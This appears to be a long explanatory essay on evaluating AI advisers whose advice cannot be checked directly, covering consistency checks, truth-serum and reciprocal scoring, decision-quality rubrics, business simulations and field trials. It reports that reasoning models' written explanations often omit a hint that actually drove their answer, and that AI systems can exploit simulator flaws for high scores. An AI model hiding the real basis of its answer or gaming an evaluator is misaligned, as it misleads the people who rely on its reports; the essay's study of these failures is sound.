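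*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses consistency to test AI systems that may be better than any human expert. People can often see that two answers are incompatible even when they cannot judge whether either one is right. The paper starts with chess because chess programs already play far better than people.

The program Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who should win. Across 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's rating by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, but its estimate fell to 0% after Black made that move.

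Language models did worse. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but in 11% of pairs the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo made bail decisions from short criminal records, and in 78 of 1,560 cases it refused bail to a defendant but granted it when the researchers made the record worse. Both models are old, but the bail example still shows how an evaluator can recognize an error without knowing what any defendant went on to do.

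Giving Leela eight times as much search made it stronger and cut its contradictions by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. But consistency alone doesn't show that a player is strong, because a beginner who rated every position as even would pass all of these chess checks and still lose to Leela.

### Whether consistency predicts accuracy

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters turn out to be more accurate. They applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight language models and measured each contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee from it. A forecaster failed a check if the contradiction was at least as bad as the one between the 60% and 50% forecasts above. The measure is stricter near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% for an event and its negation also miss 100% by ten points, but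 they score more than five times as badly.

The questions had known answers, so the researchers could compare forecasters' inconsistency with their Brier scores, which measure error. A correlation of 1 would mean that error rose in exact proportion to inconsistency.

| Correlation with Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional-probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
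| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks did only slightly better than a knowledge test unrelated to forecasting. This suggests that much of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The conditional-probability check was far more informative. It requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both. If the ministry has a 50% chance of opening the clinics, and smoking has a 40% chance of falling below 10% if they open, the chance of both must be 20%.

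This check was the best of ten on one set of questions, so its correlation of 0.92 is probably partly due to luck. A similar check that links three events also did well, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.75. One plausible reason such checks are more informative is that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including negation, but fails both of these, because half of 50% is 25%.

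All the questions resolved within months. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions due to resolve by 2028, but nobody can tell whether consistency predicts long-range accuracy equally well until those questions resolve.

A test may also stop working once developers optimize for it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove certain contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on checks for those contradictions, but not reliably more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that improved both consistency and accuracy. The researchers had GPT-5.1 forecast 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, along with related questions such as each event's negation. They then trained a smaller model to read the related forecasts together with GPT-5.1's reasoning and revise the forecasts. The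 table shows the change from the original forecasts, with contradictions measured on sets of forecasts that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained without seeing the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| GPT-5.1 told to remove the contradictions | +4.0% | −100% |

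GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction but became less accurate. Dropping the reward for consistency left many more contradictions but made no significant difference to accuracy, while hiding the reasoning removed most of the accuracy gain. The gain therefore seems to have come from using the evidence behind the forecasts. Removing a contradiction requires no evidence. If an adviser gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, changing both to 45% makes them compatible, but if the 40% was right, the change replaces a correct forecast with a wrong one.

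Comparing people with AI on consistency also requires a rule about memory. Researchers usually ask a model each question in a fresh session, but an official who gives an event a 60% chance in the morning will remember that in the afternoon and answer 40% when asked the chance that it won't happen. The official would score better partly because of this difference in procedure. The ministry could show both sides all the questions together, or give the paired questions to different officials from the same team.

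### Paying people to be honest

A second approach compares the answers of different advisers. Paying them simply for agreeing would encourage everyone to give the most popular answer. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a payment rule called the Bayesian truth serum, which is meant to avoid this. For the ministry's panel, it would work as follows:

1. Each expert privately says which programme is better.
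2. Each expert also predicts what share of the panel will choose each programme.
3. The organizer compares each programme's actual share with its average predicted share (a geometric mean).
4. An expert's answer scores ln(actual share / predicted share), and experts earn a further score for accurate predictions.

Suppose 40% of the panel choose the clinics, when the average prediction was 25%. Each person who chose the clinics scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% choose the pharmacies, when the average prediction was 75%, and each scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. So the rule rewards answers that are more common than people expected, even if only a minority chose them.

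Experts should do best by answering honestly, because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Experts who prefer the clinics will tend to predict more support for them than other experts do. They should therefore expect the average prediction of that support to be too low, and their honest answer to be more common than predicted. The same reasoning applies to experts who prefer the pharmacies.

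*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the rule by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized, 24 of which were invented. People paid according to the serum claimed to recognize fewer invented items than a control group did, even when they could earn ten cents for every item they claimed. *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) surveyed over 2,000 psychologists and found that incentives for honesty led more of them to admit to dubious practices. The effect was larger for practices they considered harder to defend.

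Other evidence is less favourable. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, a preregistered study, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to repeat an earlier finding that the serum changed people's answers to seven questions on philosophical topics such as free choice and the morality of torture. They found no significant difference, although their study could have missed a small effect. Weaver and Prelec themselves note that real surveys are unlikely to meet the theory's assumptions, including that everyone starts from the same beliefs and updates them perfectly.

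These studies measured whether the serum gets people to report what they think. Where it does, it would help a ministry whose experts hide their doubts to please the minister, but it would not help if the experts sincerely held the same mistaken belief.

### Predicting another team's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that does aim at accuracy. The organizer recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person then forecasts a quantity, such as the years of healthy life that the clinics would add if the ministry opened them immediately, and earns more the closer the forecast is to the other team's median. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and judge well, their best guess at its median is their best guess at the truth. Telling forecasters to assume that the clinics open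 immediately stops them from treating the decision to open clinics as a sign that smoking is rising.

The researchers first tried the method on ten questions that would soon have answers, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group could win a prize for accuracy, the second for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate in their central estimates (p = 0.40), and both beat the third. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast, the group with the accuracy prize did slightly better (p = 0.03).

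They then used the method on questions without answers. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 COVID-19 policies would save. The teams had not communicated, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83.

One related forecast, of deaths in 2020 without any of the new policies, could be checked. The median forecast was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. The true number was within the range that the forecasters thought possible, but the two teams had agreed closely on a central estimate that was about 100,000 too low. Both teams could still have ranked the policies well, since a ranking depends on differences between policies. Later research partly supports the ranking, but it found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the most effective single policy.

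In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using reciprocal scoring for other things that can't be checked against a known answer, including how insightful an explanation is. The score would still depend on what other forecasters believe.

### Correct dissenters and copied models

That dependence is a problem for anyone who knows something the others don't. Suppose one forecaster has found that most people who quit smoking at such clinics start again within two years. She believes the clinics would add 4,000 years of healthy life, but she expects the other team's median to be 12,000. If she wants only the money, she should answer 12,000. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters also care about being right. If she gives the two aims equal weight, her best answer is 8,000, halfway between her own estimate and the median she expects.

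Of 19 participants in the COVID-19 exercise who completed a survey, 7 said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. The average difference was about 15%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information, so that the other team is likely to find the same facts. If each of the other team's 50 members had an independent 10% chance of finding the relapse figures, the chance that all of them would miss the figures would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that anyone could look up, but they offer little protection to a forecaster with a new argument, because the other team may not think of it.

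The truth serum scores minority answers more favourably but can still penalize a dissenter who is right. If one expert in 50 answers that both programmes will fail, and the panel had expected 4% to say so, that expert scores ln(0.02/0.04) = −0.69. The claim that honest answers score best depends on people's own opinions telling them something about the opinions of others, but an expert who has seen a flaw that nobody else has noticed has no reason to think theirs does.

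Copies of one AI model create the opposite problem. They agree too easily because they have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never communicate. Suppose each forecast contains an error shared by the whole group and an independent error. The table compares copies of a model with a group of people, using invented figures in years of healthy life.

| | Shared error | Individual error | Typical gap between two forecasts | Typical distance from the truth |
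|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 900 | 100 | 141 | 906 |
| People | 300 | 600 | 849 | 671 |

The gap between two forecasts depends only on the individual errors, because the shared error cancels. The copies agree six times as closely as the people do, but their forecasts are further from the truth. Adding more copies would not help, but the median forecast of many people would be closer to the truth than one person's.

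The truth serum has a related weakness when a panel includes both people and models. If 20% of 50 people vote for the clinics, as they expected, and the ministry adds 50 copies of a model that all vote for the clinics, support rises to 60%. If the people still predict 20% while the copies correctly predict 60%, the geometric mean of the predictions is about 35%. Every vote for the clinics then scores ln(0.60/0.35), or about 0.55, because the copies have made their own answer surprisingly common. The ministry should therefore count all copies of a model as one adviser, and should not assume that models from different companies are fully independent.

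### Grading how a decision was made

Decision analysts judge the work that went into a choice. Ronald Howard, who named the field in the 1960s, taught that a good decision can have a bad outcome, and the consultant Carl Spetzler helped turn this principle into a practical checklist. *Decision Quality* (2016), by Spetzler, Hannah Winter and Jennifer Meyer, includes these five requirements, with examples here from the ministry:

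- Frame: is the ministry trying to prevent the most illness, or to help the poorest districts?
- Options: has anyone considered a tobacco tax, or a mixture of the two programmes?
- Information: how strong is the evidence on relapse, and does the plan reflect its uncertainty?
- Values: how much total health would the ministry give up for a fairer distribution?
- Logic: does the recommended programme follow from the figures and the values?

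A sixth requirement, commitment to action, is that the organization will carry out its choice. Spetzler and colleagues compare the requirements to links in a chain, so a decision is only as good as its weakest part. If a plan scored 90 out of 100 on four of the requirements above and 20 on options, the average would be a respectable 76, but the ministry should pay attention to the low score for options. Grading decisions before anyone knows the result also prevents outcome bias, the tendency to think better of decisions that turned out well.

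Helzner argues that such grading needs a stated standard. One candidate is choosing the option with the highest expected value. The ministry could then test an adviser by changing one input. If the ministry doubled the relapse rate in the files and the adviser's estimate of the clinics' benefit did not change, the adviser would not be using that information properly.

Developers of AI research assistants now grade long reports with more detailed checklists, called rubrics. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 2,500 expert-written criteria for a varied set of research requests, covering factual support, sound reasoning and clarity. The project took over 2,800 hours of human work. Leading research assistants from Google and OpenAI met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed unstated context and reasoned poorly about their findings.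 Newer systems may well score higher.

These rubrics overlap most with the decision analysts' questions about information and logic, because the request largely fixes the frame and an ordinary research report does not have to settle whose health matters most. The scoring also differs, because a rubric usually adds up points. A health strategy that met 19 of 20 equally weighted criteria would score 95%, even if the one it missed was proposing a tobacco tax that would have done more good than either programme. If the rubric also left out the tax, the strategy could score 100%, and a rival plan that proposed the tax might get no points for it.

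A ministry could combine the two methods by writing criteria under each of the five headings, hiding who wrote each plan (as in blind pairwise rating), and reporting the lowest score under any heading beside the total. The ministry would still be grading only what an adviser had written down.

### When the explanation is not the reason

An AI system's written reasoning may not describe what produced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest account should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

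The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, and a grader with a rubric might well have rewarded the extra detail. Both models date from early 2025, and the rate may differ in current systems, but the experiment shows that a thorough explanation can omit the deciding factor. In the ministry's case, an AI system might recommend clinics because a phrase in the request suggested that the minister liked them, then justify the choice with a careful discussion of heart disease.

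People's stated reasons can also differ from what influenced their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason. An official may likewise give sincere reasons for preferring pharmacies when the actual influence was having worked in one.

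The flaw is easier to investigate in an AI system. The ministry can remove the suggestive phrase and rerun the same model hundreds of times, with no memory of its earlier answer. It cannot make an official forget the minister's preference, so it could only compare different officials who had received different versions of the request. The reruns are better evidence of what influenced the AI than its explanation, but they can detect only influences that somebody thinks to vary.

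### A bad plan that passes

Some failures on these tests are stronger evidence of error than others. If an adviser's forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't matter if both forecasts would lead to the same choice. If two teams give very different estimates of the same quantity, at least one team is far from the truth. Poor reasoning is weaker evidence against a recommendation, because someone who never considered the alternatives may still have picked the best option.

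Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Suppose the AI system predicts that the clinics will add 12,000 years of healthy life and the pharmacies 9,000, and recommends the clinics. Suppose also that its probabilities are consistent and that two separate teams of forecasters arrive at about the same figures. The plan compares several options, cites the best available trial, states the ministry's aims and calculates correctly. Reruns confirm that the recommendation depended on the trial's figures.

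The trial, however, followed people for only six months, and everyone has assumed from it that three-quarters of those who quit will never smoke again. The true figure is one quarter. If the benefit is proportional to the number who quit for good, the clinics will add 4,000 years and the ministry should have chosen the pharmacies. Checks for consistency and agreement will miss the mistake, because every forecast uses the same figure and both teams read the same trial. A grader who trusts the trial will give the plan full marks for information. To find the mistake, somebody would have to open a few clinics and count how many patients were still not smoking two years later.

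## Simulations and field trials

Simulations and field trials both produce outcomes that past records lack. The ministry could build a computer model of the country's smokers, nurses and clinics, then simulate ten years of the pharmacy programme and ten years of the clinic programme from the same starting point. It would have the outcomes of both options, Y(a) and Y(b), by the end of the day, but they would come from the designer's model. The ministry could also run a small field trial by opening a few clinics and following their patients. A field trial gives real results, but only for the option that somebody carries out, so it takes many decisions and a long time.

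### Running a car company

Between February and July 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge had 344 people run a simulated car company, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). The players were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. heise online's *AI as boss* reports that the game modelled the American car industry from real data and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions in each round. Players tried to raise the company's market value and keep a virtual board from firing them.

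OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game, and the researchers compared it with the two best students and the two best managers. GPT-4o did better on almost every measure, especially at designing appealing cars while controlling costs. But it responded badly to market shocks, such as a slump modelled on the COVID-19 pandemic, and was fired by the board sooner than the students were. It had pushed hard for growth and profit after its early successes, while the best students had grown more slowly and left themselves room to adapt.

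GPT-4o did not clearly win, because keeping the job was one of the two aims. The managers made the same mistake and also lost their jobs sooner than the students, so the weakness was not unique to AI. The game's designers chose the shocks and decided when the board would lose patience, and one of the researchers had founded the company that designed the game. GPT-4o is also long out of date.

### Managing a declining product

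Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player manages a battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, an established battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new type the rest. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a limited research budget between the two. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the established battery. The new one sells well only after several years of steady research. A player who misses the sales forecasts badly or loses money three years in a row is fired.

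For comparison, the researchers used the first attempts of 249 MBA students from a leading American business school. They scored each run by averaging total profit, total revenue and the new battery's revenue in the final year, with each measure scaled from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best.

GPT-3.5 and other early models scored well below the students' average. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored above it. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, released later in 2025, scored below it. GPT-5, for example, earned relatively high profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one.

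The instructions did not specify which of the three results mattered most, so whether that was bad strategy depends partly on how the results are weighted. The table gives invented scores for two players.

| | Profit | Revenue | New battery | Equal weights | 70% weight on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious player | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Balanced player | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

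Allen and McDonald told all the models to focus on the new technology, to test whether the newer ones had been aiming for profit instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better but still trailed the best models under the original instructions, so aiming for profit explains only part of their low scores. The same instruction made o3-mini do much worse, because it neglected the old battery and lost its job early. A small change to the prompt can therefore change which model looks like the best strategist.

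The comparison with students is rougher than the comparison between models. The students were taking a course that covered disruptive technologies, which probably helped them. They also played at home, and some in later classes may have used AI despite instructions not to.

Models may already know how to win a simulation, just as they may already know the outcomes in a backtest. When the researchers asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed descriptions that matched public teaching materials. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers and rewrote the briefing. No model gave useful advice when asked about the renamed game.

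### Eleven years as a finance chief

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also includes human players but covers a longer period. In it, 11 models and two finance professionals managed the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month the player could close the books to get an accurate picture of the company, try to raise money, or do nothing. New money took one to six months to arrive. A company that ran out of cash scored zero. One that survived scored five times its last year's revenue plus its remaining cash, minus a small penalty for each request for information.

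| | Average score | Runs that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | $152.2 million | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (best model) | $78.8 million | 80% |
| GLM-5 | $29.2 million | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $26.1 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0% |

The professionals closed the books in 94% of months. They seldom tried to raise money, but succeeded in three-quarters of their attempts. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and ran out of cash every time. The best model was one of the smallest, and scored almost five times as much as a version 44 times its size. The ranking of the models is uncertain because each had about five runs and the results were so all-or-nothing.

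The human lead is large, but two people cannot represent a profession, and these two may have known that a downturn was coming. The economy followed the same path in every game, with a downturn that ruined most of the models between months 40 and 60. The professionals had built up a large cash reserve in the first 20 months. They were probably the same two experts who had checked the simulator's accounts over a full run, since their years of experience match.

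### What a high score rewards

A simulation scores players according to its designer's model of the world. Clayton Christensen, who popularized the theory of disruptive innovation, co-designed the simulation Back Bay Battery. In the game, as in the theory, the old product declines and patient investment in the new one pays off.

Real companies cannot count on that. Suppose a company will earn 100 if it stays with its old product. If it invests in a new one, it will earn 160 if the technology succeeds and 80 if it fails. Investing is better on average only if the chance of success, p, satisfies

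160p + 80(1 − p) > 100,

which means that p must be above 25%. Estimating p is the hard part of the real decision. In the game, the same investments always lead to the same breakthrough, so a player who believes in steady investment will do well without having to judge the odds. Csaszar and colleagues make a similar criticism of Allen and McDonald's test, which they say measures performance against known payoffs rather than foresight about uncertain events.

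The length of the game is another assumption. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million, and are scored on their cash at the end. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. But GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers around the middle of the game. An owner who wanted the company to last would have preferred less cash and more customers, but the score doesn't include the value of customers who remain when the game ends.

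In the same simulation, a simple rule made $15.8 million without a language model. It kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues found the rule's best settings by testing different versions in the simulator, whereas each model had only three attempts. Part of the rule's lead therefore comes from this tuning, and the same settings might fail in a real market.

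*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simulated export shop, the best strategy written by experts earned more than twice what the best of 15 models earned on average. The benchmark had no human players, so the results do not show how a manager would have done on a first attempt.

AI systems can also profit from a simulator's mistakes. Chen and colleagues give the example of Vending-Bench, an earlier business simulation in which a language model plays the supplier and may reward unrealistic promises. Their own simulation avoids this by using explicit rules for almost everything, but rules can leave things out.

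Suppose the ministry's simulator adds 20 years of healthy life for each stop-smoking clinic and doesn't account for the supply of nurses. Officials who know that nurses are scarce propose 300 clinics, for a simulated gain of 6,000 years. An AI system that has tried thousands of plans in the simulator proposes 900 clinics, for a simulated gain of 18,000 years. If the country has enough nurses for only 300 clinics, the other 600 will stand empty, and the AI's plan will achieve the same 6,000 years as the officials' plan at about three times the cost.

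Pan and colleagues looked for faults like this by comparing what happened when each part of the business was run as intended with what happened when it was neglected or misused. If a shop that ignored its customers earned as much as one that answered them, profit would be a poor measure of good management. Such tests cannot find faults that nobody thinks to look for.

### A wargame without a winner

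Some simulations have no score. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) used a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China to compare teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models. The models' choices did not change significantly when the researchers described the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

This is good evidence that those models were poor stand-ins for human teams, since a team of pacifists should behave differently from a team of sociopaths. It does not show whether the experts or the models made better decisions, because responding more forcefully than the experts did might start a needless war or deter one, and a wargame cannot show which would have happened.

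### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

In a field trial, researchers randomly assign who makes each decision or advises on it, then measure the real-world outcomes. The experiments on bail and child protection worked this way. The method also suits businesses, because their decisions can be judged by profit.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave a random selection of them access to an AI business assistant built on GPT-4. The trial lasted five months, and its main outcomes were revenues and profits.

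In the published version, Otis and colleagues report that the assistant had no detectable effect on average. But businesses that were performing poorly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those that were performing well may have done more than 15% better. Owners in both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which advice they chose to follow.

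The difference in results between weak and strong businesses is less certain than a result for the whole group, because each half contains fewer businesses. If the difference is real, the average was near zero because the assistant helped some owners and harmed others. A ministry or bank that offered the assistant to struggling businesses, which seem to need advice most, might have made them worse off.

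### Advising people and deciding alone

In the Kenyan trial, GPT-4 gave advice but the business owners made every decision, so the trial measured the combined effect of the advice and their judgment about when to take it. This can differ greatly from the quality of the advice alone. Suppose that, compared with what the owner would otherwise have done, following the AI would raise profits by 10 in 60% of decisions and lower them by 10 in the other 40%. An owner who always followed it would gain an average of 2 per decision, while one who followed it only when it helped would gain 6.

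| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Average change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong owner | 90% | 20% | +4.6 |
| Weak owner | 50% | 80% | −0.2 |
| AI deciding alone | 100% | 100% | +2.0 |

The advice is the same in all three rows. A trial with only weak owners would make the AI look useless, although it would have done better alone. If all the owners were strong, the AI would look better than it was, because they filtered out most of its mistakes.

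To learn whether people or AI decide better, and whether they do better together, researchers need three groups: people alone, people with AI advice, and AI alone. The third group is the hardest to arrange. Pan and colleagues argue that a live business is a poor place for a first test, because a model's errors can waste money, mislead customers or break the law. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 journal issue on AI and strategy, suggests that organizations will hand decisions to AI where they can most easily measure its performance. If so, trials of AI alone are likely to begin with choices such as stock orders and advertising, which are very different from decisions about a national health programme.

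A randomized experiment can also fall short if it measures ratings instead of results. Allen and McDonald describe an experiment that tested the effects of GPT-4 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a business case beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation. But their write-ups received higher scores for quality, so anyone relying on those scores would have concluded that GPT-4 had helped. In another experiment, AI led managers to consider more factors without improving their foresight, according to the Academy of Management's Technology and Innovation Management division.

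### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose that people's major decisions succeed 50% of the time, and an organization wants to know whether AI would raise this to 55%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, each group, or arm, needs about

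n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

decisions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets reflects how much luck affects the results. For a rise from 50% to 55%,

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

The table shows how long this would take an organization that makes five major decisions a year.

| Rise in success rate | Decisions per arm | Years to fill one arm | Years for both arms |
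|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 312 | 624 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 77 | 154 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 | 18 | 36 |

The last column is twice the one before it because the two arms share the same five decisions a year. Halving the difference makes the trial about four times as long, since the formula divides by the square of the difference. An organization acting alone could therefore detect only a very large improvement within one manager's career, and it would still have to wait for the last results.

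The Kenyan trial was feasible because it had hundreds of separate businesses. But even with 640 businesses split evenly into two groups, a simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect only if the effect was at least 0.22 standard deviations. Researchers can detect somewhat smaller effects by adjusting for each business's earlier performance. The trial detected no average effect, but there could still have been a modest gain or loss.

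### Pooling decisions across organizations

One hundred organizations contributing five decisions each per year would take just over six years to supply the 3,120 decisions needed for the smaller effect. They would first have to agree on what counts as a success. A hospital might count lives saved, while a retailer might count profit after three years. Scoring each outcome as a success or failure would make them comparable, but a small loss would then count the same as a bankruptcy. The organizations would also have to let researchers see confidential plans, and those willing to might not be typical.

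Chance could assign whole organizations to use AI or not. But decisions within one organization tend to turn out alike, because they share the same managers and market, so each one provides less new information. If each organization contributes m decisions and the correlation between their results is ρ, the number of decisions needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each organization contributes ten decisions, and decisions from the same organization have a correlation of 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.9, from 3,120 decisions in 312 organizations to about 5,900 in 590.

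Researchers could largely avoid this drawback by assigning each decision separately, so that every organization used AI for some decisions and not others. But managers who read an AI warning in March that they are underestimating construction costs may apply the lesson in June to a decision they are supposed to make without AI. This would make the two arms more alike and hide part of the AI's benefit.

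A pooled trial also estimates an average effect, which may not apply to any particular organization in it. The Kenyan results suggest that the same assistant can help some organizations and harm others, and measuring these differences takes many more cases than measuring the average.

### When the model changes during the trial

The Kenyan trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so it gives limited guidance on how a current assistant would perform. A newer model could do worse, since in the Back Bay Battery simulation the models from late 2025 scored lower than some that were less than a year older.

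A trial that lasts several years can use the same AI model throughout, which gives a clear result for that model, but by the end nobody may want it or its developer may have withdrawn it. If the trial instead upgrades whenever a better model appears, the result is an average over several models. For example, if 100 organizations upgrade every year and AI raises the success rate by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points in successive years, the measured gain will be about 5 points, although the current model's gain is 10. Using only the final year's data would leave 250 decisions in each arm, and reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 per arm.

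A trial with upgrades shows whether an organization gains by always using the latest model. To interpret the result, researchers have to record which version advised on each decision. Allen and McDonald used dated versions of models where they could, because companies often update consumer chatbots without telling users. Results also depend on the surrounding software. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through their developers' own coding tools instead of the benchmark's basic setup, both models did worse.

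Early indicators such as a surrogate index could provide some results sooner, but using them may reward plans that improve the indicator more than the outcome.

### When one organization's choice affects another

The usual calculation for a trial also assumes that a decision in one arm does not change results in the other, which is false when participants compete. Suppose two neighbouring food stalls each earn 100 a week. One owner cuts prices on the advice of an AI and draws 10 a week away from the other stall. The stall with the adviser now earns 110 and the other earns 90, so the measured gain is 20. If both owners had the adviser and followed it, neither would take customers from the other, and both would earn 100 or less.

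The figure of 20 fairly describes the difference between having the adviser and being the only one without it, but it is a bad guide to whether giving every stall an adviser would make the town richer. Researchers could test that by assigning whole towns to use AI or not, though each town would then count as little more than one case. Csaszar and colleagues expect a similar effect among large companies, where accurate foresight may stop being an advantage once everyone can buy it.

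Simulations can show how much competitors matter, at least within the designer's model. *ERPBench* (2026) gives models the same 100 business problems in two settings. In one they face fixed opponents, and in the other they share a market with companies run by other models, so researchers can check whether their assessment of a model holds in both. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which AI agents run all six farmers, roasters and retailers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most over 90 simulated days, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. But an agent's income in such a market depends on its customers and suppliers, so a different set of companies might have produced a different winner.

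The ministry would have the same difficulty if it assigned some districts to the officials' plan and others to the AI's. Clinics in one district might hire nurses away from the next, improving one plan's results and worsening the other's. The ministry could use only districts that are far apart, but it would then have fewer to compare.

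## Inferring performance on uncheckable tasks from checkable ones

The ministry could also stop trying to measure the two recommendations and look at the advisers' records on other tasks. AI systems now beat experts at many tasks whose answers somebody can check. The ministry might therefore presume that AI also gives better advice where nobody can check it. The argument runs as follows:

1. On most tasks where people can check the answers, AI does better than human experts.
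2. Skill at checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, about as well for AI as for people.
3. So, without specific evidence to the contrary, we should presume that AI does better on uncheckable tasks too.

The conclusion is a default that evidence can overturn, so a ministry that accepted it would follow the AI unless its officials could show why a case was different. Meehl faced a similar question about the formulas that beat clinicians, and he was cautious about extending that result to new kinds of prediction.

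### Mathematics and diagnosis

AI has improved fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Its 50 hardest problems are called Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these by spending several weeks on a research question and turning the result into a problem that a computer can mark. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch released it in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved.

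FrontierMath Tier 4 problems are checkable because each has one definite answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that a model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if it is correct and none otherwise. Nobody has to judge the reasoning, which makes the task narrower than mathematical research. On the first three Tier 4 problems that models solved, they reached the right answers partly by making correct assumptions without properly justifying them. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

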